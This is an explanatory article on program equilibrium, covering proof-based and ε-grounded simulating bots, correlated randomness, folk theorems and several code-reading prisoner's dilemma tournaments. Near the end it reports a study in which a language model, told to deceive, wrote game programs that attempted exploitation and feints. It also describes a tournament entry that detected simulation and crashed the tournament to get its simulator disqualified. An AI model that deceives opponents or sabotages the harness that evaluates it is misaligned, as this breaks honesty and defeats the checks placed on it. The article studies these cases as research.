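When proofs have limited length, it is still unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, both of its searches have the same limit $k$. To cooperate with a copy, it has to prove within $k$ symbols that the copy's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. A proof of this always exists, because the search is finite, but it may be too long. The two PrudentBots cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect otherwise. Showing that it fits would answer the open question in logic of whether the system can prove, in about $n$ symbols, that none of its proofs of up to $n$ symbols reaches a contradiction. PrudentBot's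 matches with proof-based FairBot and CIMCIC depend on the same question. Its match with ε-grounded FairBot should not, because ε-grounded FairBot doesn't search for proofs, and a short proof is enough to show how often it defects against DefectBot.

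## Other games and more than two players

Copying the opponent makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma because both players have the same two actions and the fitting reply to each action is the same action. A buyer can't copy a seller in this way, because a buyer and a seller choose between different things. Oesterheld therefore replaced copying with an arbitrary rule, written π:

```
def EpsilonGroundedPiBot(opponent_source):
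    if random() < ε:
        return opening()
    return π(run(opponent_source, my_source))
```

`opening()` is the action the program takes without looking at the opponent. π turns the opponent's simulated action into a reply, and both may use random numbers. If the opening is C and π copies the simulated action, this ε-grounded π-bot is ε-grounded FairBot.

### Strategies for repeated games as programs

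An opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move define both a program and a strategy for a repeated game. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy. For example, ε-grounded FairBot inherits properties of tit for tat.

The calls in a chain again correspond to rounds in reverse order. So if both programs use the same ε, each program's action has the same distribution as that player's last move in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

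The two programs still run separate chains, which usually differ in length, whereas the last moves in a repeated game come from the same round. This doesn't affect average payoffs in an *additively separable* game, where each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 have this property, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't, which is why a deviator could earn more in the repeated game than in the program game.

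One inherited property is exploitability, which is how far an opponent's payoff can exceed the program's own. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests rules that are slightly more cooperative than the opponent, which might lead both players towards a better outcome but also give an exploiter more. Suppose each player has 4 units and can give any of them away, and each unit is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other player. A program might open by giving nothing and otherwise give one unit more than the opponent did, up to 4. With ε = 0.1, two copies of this program each give about 3.1 units on average. Two programs that open by giving nothing and otherwise match the opponent would never give anything.

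An opponent that never gives anything still receives one unit from the generous program in 90% of matches. Two copies of the program also aren't in equilibrium, because a player who gives 3 units gets the same reply as one who gives 4. Oesterheld suspects that rules based on punishment are enough to describe which equilibria are possible, and that slight generosity matters more for playing well against unfamiliar opponents.

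Filan points out that a player could respond to an uncooperative opponent by punishing it or by choosing an action that is safe whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting does both. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, going straight punishes a driver who won't swerve, but swerving is safer. The choice of π determines which of these the program does.

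### Strategies that need more than one simulation

An ε-grounded π-bot gets a single action from its simulation, so it can't use a strategy that needs to know more. Two well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma are therefore out of reach:

- *Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. The program would have to find out its own previous move as well as the opponent's.
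- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for ever. The program would have to find out what happened in every earlier round.

Running more simulations is the obvious remedy, but it makes the calls multiply, as they did against the opponent that always runs ε-grounded FairBot twice. A program that simulates $m$ programs with probability $1-\varepsilon$ starts $m(1-\varepsilon)$ new runs on average, and each of these does the same. If this average is above 1, the process has a positive probability of never ending.

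The same thing happens with more than two players, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also notes. A player with two opponents would naturally simulate both, which requires $2(1-\varepsilon) \le 1$, so ε must be at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every run halts with probability 1, but Cooper and colleagues show that the average running time is still infinite. The minimum ε rises to 2/3 with three opponents and 9/10 with ten, and programs that so often act without simulating their opponents can hardly deter them.

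### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can avoid this growth by simulating only one opponent, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including their own, and each defector adds 2 to only their own. Every program copies the move of the player it simulates.

Suppose Player 1 defects with probability $q$, and let $p$ be the probability that each of the others then defects. Player 2's program simulates Player 1 half the time it simulates anyone, and Player 3 the other half, so

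$$p = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\,q + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\,p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,q.$$

Player 1 gains $q$ by defecting and loses $2p$ because the others defect too. Defecting gives no net gain if ε is at most 1/3. The players could also simulate each other in a ring, with Player 1 simulating Player 2, Player 2 simulating Player 3 and Player 3 simulating Player 1. By a similar calculation, defecting then gives no net gain for ε up to about 0.38.

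Nobody in this game needs to know who defected first, because a defection punishes everyone else equally. Cooper and colleagues give another game in which this does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or move 3 from Player 2 to Player 3, or move 3 in the other direction. If Player 2 defects, the payoffs depend on how the others respond:

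| Response to Player 2's defection | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Only Player 3 defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Only Player 1 acts, taking 3 from Player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects and Player 1 takes 3 from Player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 3 defects and Player 1 takes 3 from Player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

If everybody cooperates and Player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Defecting makes Player 2 worse off only in the fourth row, where both of the other players punish Player 2.

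Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2 or Player 3 with equal probability and takes 3 from whichever player it finds defecting. If Player 2 defects and ε is close to zero, Player 3's program almost always simulates Player 2 and copies the defection. Player 1's program then finds a defection whichever player it simulates. Half the time it simulates Player 3, takes 3 from Player 3, who was only punishing Player 2, and gives it to Player 2. Player 2 averages 8 and profits by defecting.

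Player 1 could simulate Player 2 more often than Player 3. This deters Player 2 only if the two probabilities differ by at least 2/3. But deterring Player 3 requires the same difference in the other direction, so Player 1 can't deter both. Taking 3 from the player who *wasn't* seen defecting fails in a similar way.

### Simulating everyone at the same depth

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all simulations stop together. In their first setting, every program can read a shared random sequence as well as its own private one. Their program, the *correlated ε-grounded π-bot*, works as follows:

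1. It reads the shared sequence until it finds a number below ε. It calls the position of that number $T$, counting from 0.
2. If $T = 0$, it plays the opening action.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the shared sequence. For round $t$, which goes from 1 to $T$, it removes the first $T + 1 - t$ numbers.
4. It collects the resulting actions into a history of $T$ rounds, applies π to that history and returns the result.

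Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is in position 3, so $T = 3$:

| Round | Sequence that the programs receive | $T$ in that run | What each program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, … | 0 | Plays its opening action |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, … | 1 | Applies π to round 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 2 | Applies π to rounds 1 and 2 |
| Actual game | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 3 | Applies π to rounds 1 to 3 |

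In the game with transfers, suppose Player 2's program defects whenever $T$ is at least 1. Everybody cooperates in round 1, and Player 2 alone defects in round 2. In round 3, Player 3 defects in response and Player 1 takes 3 from Player 2. Player 1's program therefore has a history in which Player 2 was the first to defect, so it correctly takes 3 from Player 2 in the actual game. Player 3's program has the same history because it used the same sequence.

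π can now be any rule based on the whole history, including grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The programs form a decentralised version of the joint simulation device that Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied, in which one device simulates all the players together.

These are the programs that need to store and reuse results to keep their average running time finite. With three players and $T = 3$, a program that doesn't do this starts 63 runs, including nested ones, but only nine are distinct. With $T = 10$, it starts more than a million runs, of which 30 are distinct.

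### Halting when the programs differ

Each simulation receives a sequence with fewer numbers left before the stopping point, so no chain of calls can be more than $T$ levels deep. The programs also halt if they use different values of ε. Suppose one program in the example uses 0.1 and another uses 0.5. The second stops reading at 0.35 and works with a shorter history. The first continues to 0.04, where every program plays its opening action. In general, the smallest ε determines the maximum depth.

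However, halting doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the programs use different values of ε, their round counts can differ, and their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game. Oesterheld accepts in the interview with Filan that the players must coordinate more closely than with the original ε-grounded π-bots. The players also have to use the same source of random numbers, because using different public sources is equivalent to having no shared sequence.

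A player might instead submit a program of a completely different design. Cooper and colleagues prove that the match still halts if, among other conditions, the new program doesn't run itself and there is a fixed limit $c$ on how many numbers it removes before running the others. Without that limit, it could keep skipping the numbers at which the other programs stop. With the limit, it can't skip a run of $c+1$ consecutive numbers below ε, and such a run eventually appears with probability 1. With ε = 0.1 and $c = 2$, the first such run ends after about 1,100 numbers on average.

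### Private random numbers

A player could try to get around the shared sequence by submitting a program that uses its private numbers to decide whether to defect. The other programs don't have those numbers, so they can't reproduce the decision in a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues deal with this by changing how a program runs the others. If the simulated program reads a private number, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, which π can treat as a deviation and punish. Ideally, the simulation would return the symbol only if the program's action depended on a private number, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always determine this. Passing the private sequence on to another simulation doesn't count as reading it.

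Punishment sometimes requires private randomness, since a predictable punishment may be easy to avoid. The punishers' simulated actions then appear as the special symbol too. Other players don't punish them for this, because the history contains an earlier deviation by someone else.

Filan objects that people might reasonably regard their private numbers as their own business. Oesterheld agrees that the scheme should perhaps be more tolerant and says the right response depends on the game. Punishment may be unnecessary if private randomness does no harm. But if there are 20 resources and a thief picks one at random, the others may have to predict which one to stop the theft. A program that has to choose a password is an awkward case, because the shared sequence would reveal the password to everybody. The threat of punishment would then have to deter the other players from using it.

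### The payoffs that a shared sequence allows

If all but one of the players submit correlated ε-grounded π-bots with the same ε, the last player faces the same choices as in a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. If the players can reach a combination of payoffs on average, using jointly randomised actions if necessary, and it gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of these programs produces it for small enough ε.

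Tennenholtz's theorem, in comparison, allows payoffs exactly equal to the minimax but requires the players to choose their actions independently. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 3, 1 and 0, where no ε-grounded FairBot sustains cooperation. With a shared sequence, two players can take turns exploiting each other in the imaginary rounds and earn 3.5 each on average. They can also sustain mutual cooperation with grim trigger. A player gains 4 by defecting in the round that counts but loses at least 2 by defecting earlier. Each defection falls in the round that counts with probability ε and earlier with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so a player can't gain on average by defecting if ε is at most 1/3.

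Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If two or more hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does.
- Otherwise, if anybody defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
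- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

A single lawyer is no use against a defector, so two pirates must act together to punish one. The shared sequence makes this easy, since each program can cooperate as long as the history contains only cooperation and hire a lawyer otherwise. A defector gains at most 4 in the last round and loses at least 1 if the others find the defection in an earlier round, so cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/5.

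Oesterheld tells Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems, which game theorists often see as good news. The minimax payoff can be very low, so the equilibria include many bad outcomes. But with the shared sequence, the possible payoffs form a region without gaps, which may make it easier to find a compromise than if there were only a few separate points.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players can generate the shared sequence without a central authority if each puts a random string of bits in their program. The programs combine all the strings, for example by making each bit of the result 1 if an odd number of players have a 1 in that position. As long as one player chooses their string uniformly at random, the result is random and nobody else can influence it. The programs then use it as a seed for a longer sequence. Because the seed is finite, there is a largest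 possible $T$, at which a program can rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that a long enough seed would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the details to future work.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* also makes simulations stop together, using a shared device that checks how deeply each call is nested. Their programs can read their opponents' action probabilities, so they need to look back only one round. Cooper and colleagues' programs see only one sampled action from each simulation and rely on a longer history.

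### Without a shared sequence

If there is no shared sequence, each program can follow the same procedure using its own random numbers. These *uncorrelated* ε-grounded π-bots still halt, because each program gives its own numbers to every program it simulates. But each program now constructs a different history. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes two players who face a third, Alice. One player's simulations may show Alice defecting and the two players punishing her, while the other's may show all three cooperating. The first player then punishes Alice alone in the actual game.

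Cooper and colleagues show that this rules out full cooperation between the pirates. Suppose Pirate 1's program defects with probability $q$ and uses the trick described earlier of basing the decision on a random number that every simulation still includes. Another program then finds a defection with probability at most $q$, however many rounds it simulates.

If $q = 0.1$ and the other two pirates hire lawyers when they find a defection, each hires them in about 10% of matches. They do so independently, so both have lawyers in only about 1% of matches. Pirate 1 therefore gets away with nearly every defection and earns about 10.4 on average.

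The others could punish by defecting instead, which doesn't require them to act together. At $q = 0.1$ this works very well. Their defections mostly happen when Pirate 1 is cooperating and leave Pirate 1 with nothing, so Pirate 1 averages only 8.7. But if Pirate 1 defects more often, this punishment stops working, because Pirate 1 gets 14 from every defection that two lawyers don't prevent. Here are Pirate 1's average payoffs when the others detect defections as often as possible:

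| How often Pirate 1 defects | Others hire lawyers | Others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 75% | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 90% | 9.87 | 12.61 |

At 75%, either punishment leaves Pirate 1 with more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues check that mixing the two punishments doesn't help either. So the pirates can't sustain full cooperation with these programs, although each prefers full cooperation to the 9 that lawyers would guarantee.

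### Equilibria that survive

The pirate example leads to a general condition. Let $s_i$ be the strategy that player $i$ is supposed to play and $v_i$ the resulting payoff. Suppose player $i$ plays some other strategy $s_i'$ with probability $q$. Every other player $j$ then punishes with probability close to $q$, independently of player $i$'s actual move, using a reply $S_j(s_i')$ that depends on the observed deviation. Cooper and colleagues prove that an equilibrium requires

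$$v_i \;\ge\; \min_{S}\;\max_{q,\,s_i'}\; u_i\Big((1-q)s_i + q\,s_i',\;\big((1-q)s_j + q\,S_j(s_i')\big)_{j\ne i}\Big).$$

The other players must have a set of punishments that makes every deviation unprofitable at every frequency. A slightly stricter condition, that deviating lowers the deviator's payoff by at least some small multiple of $q$, is also sufficient.

For very rare deviations, the condition is simpler, because a deviation and a punishment almost never happen in the same match. A player's gain from deviating alone must not exceed the sum of its losses when each of the other players punishes alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means $T - R$ can't exceed $R - S$, where $T$ is again the temptation payoff. The payoffs 7, 3, 1 and 0 fail this condition, so looking back over more rounds doesn't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium there unless the players share a random sequence.

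If a game is additively separable, a deviation and its punishments don't have to happen in the same match. Cooper and colleagues show that in these games the uncorrelated programs can reach any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This includes cooperation in the game with transfers. Player 1's program identifies the first defector from its own simulated history, and it doesn't need to punish in the same matches as Player 3's.

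The uncorrelated programs also improve on the original π-bots in some two-player games. In one example, Player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to Player 2, and sending doubles the money. Player 2 then returns either 4 or 2 dollars and keeps the rest. The players might want Player 1 to send the money and Player 2 to return each amount about half the time, so that both earn about 3 dollars on average.

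An original π-bot can't enforce this, because when Player 2 returns only 2, that may be either a deviation or what Player 2 is supposed to do on that occasion. The new programs solve this by having Player 2 alternate, returning 4 in odd rounds and 2 in even rounds. Player 1's program keeps the money if the last simulated round was odd and Player 2 returned only 2. For small ε, this is an equilibrium. Because the first round is odd, Player 1 earns slightly more than 3 and so has no reason to keep the money.

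### Other programs that only simulate

The uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots are only one design, so another simulating program might do better. To study all such programs, Cooper and colleagues define a program as *simulationist* if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against the players' own programs or other simulationist programs.

The second requirement stops a program from inspecting its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose Player 2 submits ε-grounded FairBot, and Player 1's program runs it against a third program that outputs C only if its opponent's code contains an extra space. FairBot runs this third program on FairBot's own code and usually copies the result. Player 1's program can therefore usually detect whether FairBot's code contains the extra space without reading that code directly.

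In a second trust game, other simulationist programs can do better than the uncorrelated π-bots. Player 1 again keeps 3 dollars or sends them to be doubled, but now Player 2 either returns 4 or keeps all 6. If Player 2 is meant to return 4 every time, keeping everything raises Player 2's payoff from 2 to 6. Player 1 can punish this only by keeping the 3 dollars, which lowers Player 2's payoff from 2 to 0. The gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 2, so the uncorrelated π-bots can't sustain this outcome.

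But Player 2 doesn't need to simulate anybody, and can submit a program that simply returns 4. Player 1's program can then run it twice on separate random numbers and send the money only if both runs return 4. If Player 2 keeps everything with probability $g$, Player 2's average payoff is

$$(1-g)^2\,(2 + 4g) = 2 - 6g^2 + 4g^3,$$

which is less than 2 for any $g$ above 0. With only one run it would be $(1-g)(2+4g)$, and Player 2 could earn 2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time.

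### Why simulation alone falls short

Even so, no simulationist programs that satisfy the halting condition, which excludes ExtortBot's kind of threat, can make the pirates cooperate fully without a shared sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove this by measuring the depth of each program's simulations. A program that simulates no others has depth 0, one that simulates only depth-0 programs has depth 1, and so on. A program's depth can vary from match to match with the random numbers.

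A deviator can submit a program that first runs the original program, counts its depth, and deviates only if the depth is at least some number $t_0$. Any simulation inside another player's program is shallower than that program, so the other player can't detect the deviation unless their own program's depth is at least $t_0 + 1$.

For the pirates, choose the largest $t_0$ for which Pirate 1's program has depth at least $t_0$ in 75% of matches or more. The argument then has three steps:

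1. Suppose Pirate 1 defects at depth $t_0$ or more. The others can't deter this by defecting, since Pirate 1 would still get 14 in at least 75% of matches, or 10.5 on average. They have to hire lawyers. Even if Pirate 3 always detected the defection, Pirate 2 would have to detect it at least 75% of the time. So Pirate 2's program must have depth at least $t_0 + 1$ in 75% of matches.
2. Now suppose Pirate 2 defects at depth $t_0 + 1$ or more. By the same reasoning, Pirate 1's program must have depth at least $t_0 + 2$ in 75% of matches.
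3. But $t_0$ was the largest depth that Pirate 1's program reaches this often, which is a contradiction.

Each pirate's program would have to simulate more deeply than the other's. Tennenholtz's construction avoids this problem because the programs compare texts, so every program detects any change in the code immediately. The pirates can therefore cooperate fully with exact copies, or with simulation and a shared sequence, but not with simulation alone.

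Nobody knows exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can reach without shared randomness. The argument about depth gives a condition that every such equilibrium must meet, but the condition may not be sufficient. For two players, Cooper and colleagues show that a large class of efficient outcomes meets it. In these outcomes, each player gets more than their minimax payoff, and no other pair of strategies makes one player better off without hurting the other. It is still unknown whether programs can reach all of these outcomes.

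Such programs may need a different distribution of simulation depths for each player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens choose whether to pay taxes. Tax evasion hurts a dictatorship only if all 99 citizens evade at once. To deter a government from choosing dictatorship in most matches, all of them must therefore detect it in the same match often enough. They detect it independently, so each citizen's chance of detection must be very high, and some of their programs must often simulate more deeply than the government's. But a citizen who very rarely evades taxes gains 1 each time and loses only 0.1 whenever the government responds while that citizen is paying. The government must therefore detect rare evasion more than ten times as often as it happens, which requires its program to simulate more deeply than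 the citizen's in extreme cases. The programs can't meet both requirements if each stops with a constant probability at each step, as ε-grounded programs do. Cooper and colleagues found other distributions of depth that pass the test.

They also sketch a program that combines such distributions with many independent simulations of the early rounds, as in the second trust game. They conjecture which equilibria it could reach but haven't proved it. Oesterheld tells Filan he is fairly sure that proof-based programs with a shared random sequence could also reach every payoff in the folk theorem, probably by combining proof search with ε-grounding, but nobody has published a proof.

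## What happened when such programs were played

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised what seems to have been the first tournament in which prisoner's dilemma programs could read each other's code. MimicBot, which works like ε-grounded FairBot, came from the online discussion before the deadline. Entrants could have used the idea, but the top three programs ignored their opponents and chose at random.

### A tournament that random programs won

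Each entrant submitted a function in the programming language Scheme. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once. Two programs that cooperated got 2 points each, and two that defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the cooperator got 0. Universal cooperation would therefore have earned every program 40 points. A program that crashed or took longer than ten seconds got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

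A participant later repeated the whole tournament 100 times. Here are some of the results:

| Program | Official score | Average over 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Defects at random 80% of the time (the winner) | 39 | 34.95 |
| Two programs that flip a fair coin | 38 and 36 | 32.03 and 32.48 |
| Always defects, in practice | 34 | 36.15 |
| Waits nine seconds, then defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.1 each |
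| Looks for certain words in the opponent's code | 20 | 24.24 |

The official scores depended heavily on luck. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but finished up to four points apart, and the winner came third on average when the tournament was repeated.

The program with the best average was designed to cooperate with CooperateBot so that it would look trustworthy to opponents that tested for this. It waited nine seconds and then defected against every other program. An opponent that ran it twice ran out of time and earned 0 instead of 1. The delay didn't raise the program's own payoff, but it could improve its ranking by lowering a rival's score. Its average of 37.08 implies that about seven of the 17 opponents other than the CooperateBots cooperated with it.

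The program that placed second in the repeat runs was meant to cooperate. It mimicked its opponent only if the opponent passed a test for simulating others properly. Its author had expected many programs of this kind and a lot of mutual cooperation, but in the official run the program defected against everybody.

Random programs also benefited when opponents simulated them, happened to get a C and cooperated. But random play isn't a good response to ε-grounded FairBot. With these payoffs and ε = 0.1, the winning program would earn 1.36 on average against it, while a copy of ε-grounded FairBot would earn 2.

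The winner chose at random, although in the interview with Filan, Oesterheld remembers it as a program that contained the words other programs looked for and defected anyway. Programs that looked for such words still did badly. The one in last place cooperated with code that contained the word "quine" and with code that contained none of "quine", "eval" and "thread", so it would have cooperated with DefectBot.

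Oesterheld later wrote a Scheme version of ε-grounded FairBot, which appears in the 2018 write-up *Testing ε-GroundedFairBot in a Transparent Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*. Like the more elaborate entries in Mennen's tournament, the program reconstructs its own source code. Mennen's payoffs lower the limit on ε from 2/3 to 1/2, because a defector gains 1 and the opponent's response can take away only 2.

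In a field like Mennen's, the program would probably lose more points by failing to exploit CooperateBots than by cooperating at random. Random cooperation loses it ε points on average against each DefectBot, so even against 17 DefectBots it would lose only 1.7 points at ε = 0.1. It would give up 3 points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots instead of exploiting them.

### Repeated matches with simulation

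A second tournament, in 2014, had only eleven programs, which could simulate their opponents but not read their code. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and the lowest scorers dropped out until the remaining programs tied or one was left. The organiser ran this tournament 1,000 times.

In 963 of the runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with one another throughout. All three simulated the future of the match to test whether the opponent would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and usually defected if it wouldn't. This question, "Would you still cooperate if I defected?", is much easier to answer in a repeated game because a program can simulate its opponent with a different history.

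Another program, TatForTit, won 32 of the runs by defecting near the end of matches in the final. A competitor whose program was one of the three usual finalists calculated that such a defection lowered TatForTit's score by 2 points and its opponent's by 5. This made sense for a player who wanted to finish first, though not for one who only wanted a high score.

### Programs of at most 240 characters

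The best-documented tournament is Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Each entrant could submit up to three JavaScript programs, one of them in private, and people could bet on the winner. Each program played every program once, including itself, in a match of 1 to 100 games. The payoffs were the same as in Mennen's tournament, and the organiser, Isaac King, averaged them over the games in each match.

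Of the 62 submissions, only 42 took part in the final tournament. King excluded eight beforehand, mostly because they modified variables outside their own code. Another twelve failed during play, eight because of syntax errors and none because they exceeded the one-second time limit. In total, 32% of the submissions were excluded or failed, close to Oesterheld's guess that 30% of tournament entries don't work, although some of the excluded programs might have run without problems.

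Filan, who came third, recalls that "a lot of people" checked the opponent's code for a string that stood for a promise to cooperate. At least four of the public entries relied on features of the code's text. One cooperated if the opponent's code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate. Another cooperated with copies of itself and with any program that didn't mention "Math", which JavaScript programs need for random numbers. A third only checked whether the code was longer than 15 characters, and a fourth counted ones and zeros. Filan thinks such checks were still better than nothing for people who couldn't fit a cleverer analysis into 240 characters.

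The winning program, by a participant called Multicore, simulated its opponent three times in each game. The simulations predicted the opponent's move in that game and its moves in the next two games if Multicore's program defected twice. If the predicted moves were cooperate, defect and defect, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBot, defected against DefectBot and cooperated with programs that punished defection. A separate clause made it cooperate with itself, which it recognised by its identity number.

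To avoid an endless chain of simulations, the program identified itself to the simulated opponent as tit for tat. ε-grounded FairBot uses random cooperation for the same purpose.

One entry in the tournament also worked like StackReader, the program that looks up its caller. King had provided a function for running other programs, but a program run with it could detect that it was being simulated. The entry used this to shut down the whole tournament whenever another program simulated it, which got the simulating program disqualified. The entry stayed in and scored 66, well above the average of 59.5. Multicore avoided this by fitting a shortened copy of King's code for running programs into the 240 characters, so that the simulation looked like the actual game.

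Here are some of the scores. If all 42 programs had cooperated, each would have earned 84.

| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator | 85.5 | 1 |
| Program with prepared responses to particular opponents | 80.0 | 2 |
| Filan's program, which also seemed to target particular opponents | 76.7 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 66.2 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 26 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 42 |

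Random programs did badly this time. In Multicore's analysis of 100 repeats, only the two CooperateBots ranked below the purely random program.

### Winning a tournament and being stable

Opponents cooperated with CooperateBot in about 50% of games and with DefectBot in about 18%. These rates follow from the two programs' scores, since both earn 2 whenever their opponent cooperates and DefectBot earns another 1 in every game.

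A player who switched from always defecting to always cooperating would therefore have raised the opponents' rate of cooperation by 32 percentage points. With these payoffs, the switch benefits the player only if that rate rises by at least 50 points. Against ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1, it would rise by 90 points.

DefectBot thus beat CooperateBot because too few opponents based their moves on how the other program would behave. This is useful to someone entering the same tournament, but it isn't evidence against the cooperative equilibrium, which depends on how a player does against an opponent who submits ε-grounded FairBot or a similar program.

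Multicore's program might do less well against people who had read it. It tests opponents against a stand-in, tit for tat, and any such test can be fooled by an opponent that cooperates with the stand-in but defects against the program itself. This trick would have worked only in the first game of each of Manifold's repeated matches, because Multicore's program then copied the real defection, but it would work every time in a one-shot game. Nobody in the tournament could prepare for the program because Multicore had submitted it privately.

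Rankings and betting also gave the players other goals. Some entries cooperated only with particular identity numbers. Four such programs favoured Multicore's number, although Multicore hadn't arranged this, and two favoured the runner-up's. Multicore found that the order of the top five would have been the same without those points. One participant explained that the easiest way to profit was to pick a good program somebody else had submitted, help it win and bet on it. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit three programs, two of which cooperated only with the third.

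Manifold's second tournament was better suited to testing stability. It had three rounds, and King would publish all the programs after each round so that entrants could respond to them. A program that failed to answer in time got 0, and its opponent got 3 whatever it did. This meant that entrants with bugs no longer lost the whole tournament, but it also rewarded programs for making an opponent time out.

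Simulation also became much slower, because each simulated program now ran in a separate process. Multicore reported that even simple programs regularly failed to finish within 200 milliseconds. That would be a serious problem for ε-grounded FairBot, which needs an average of nine simulations against a copy of itself when ε = 0.1.

### Programs written by a language model

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a language model write the programs. They first tested whether such models understand strategic code. Twelve models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct. It still got 84% after the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings.

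The models did significantly worse on strategies that use random numbers, as ε-grounded FairBot does. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

For the games themselves, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used only one model, Kimi K2. In each of ten stages, two copies of it each wrote a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game. Before writing the next program, each copy could read the program its opponent had just used. The researchers ran every pairing ten times in two games:

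- The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- The Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for a coin of their own colour, but loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Cooperation means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

The researchers gave the model one of three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so with deception where useful. Programs of all three types generally earned the most against cooperative programs, those written under the second instruction. The other two types exploited the cooperative programs only moderately, and the deceptive programs didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

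A second model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics. Cooperative programs mostly defended themselves against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive programs attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the model settled on variants of tit for tat that responded to earlier moves. The closest thing to simulation in the discussion of the results is a deceptive program for the Coin Game. It predicted the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves, using a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's code, and chose the move with the best resulting score. It did not cooperate at random.

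This is weak evidence about program equilibrium because the programs played ten rounds per stage, so they could sustain cooperation without reading any code, by punishing a defection in the next round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that were transparent to each other did not converge on cooperation.

They then applied replicator dynamics to a population of the three types. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on its starting mixture. These calculations treat the average payoffs between types as fixed, so they don't account for the model writing new programs as the population changes.

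### Partial information about the opponent

Programs in all these experiments could read or run the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs know less about their opponents. A program might be able to ask its opponent questions without seeing how it works, or know only which company made the opponent.

In their model, each program receives a list giving the probability of each program it might face. The list depends on the opponent's actual program, but different opponents may produce the same list. If the list always assigns probability 1 to the correct program, the game is an ordinary program game. If the list is the same for every opponent, the game reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

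Duclaux and colleagues tested proof-based programs between these extremes. More transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged in populations evolving under replicator dynamics. The programs came from a fixed, finite set, so the experiments don't show what would happen if players could invent new programs to exploit the missing information.

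Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how often programs recognise defectors. Suppose a program recognises a defector with probability $t$ and defects, but otherwise mistakes it for a cooperator and cooperates. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the defector earns $4 - 3t$ on average, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation when $t$ is below 1/3.

An ε-grounded program also ignores its opponent with probability ε, so the condition for cooperation becomes

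$$(1-\varepsilon)\,t \geq \frac{1}{3}.$$

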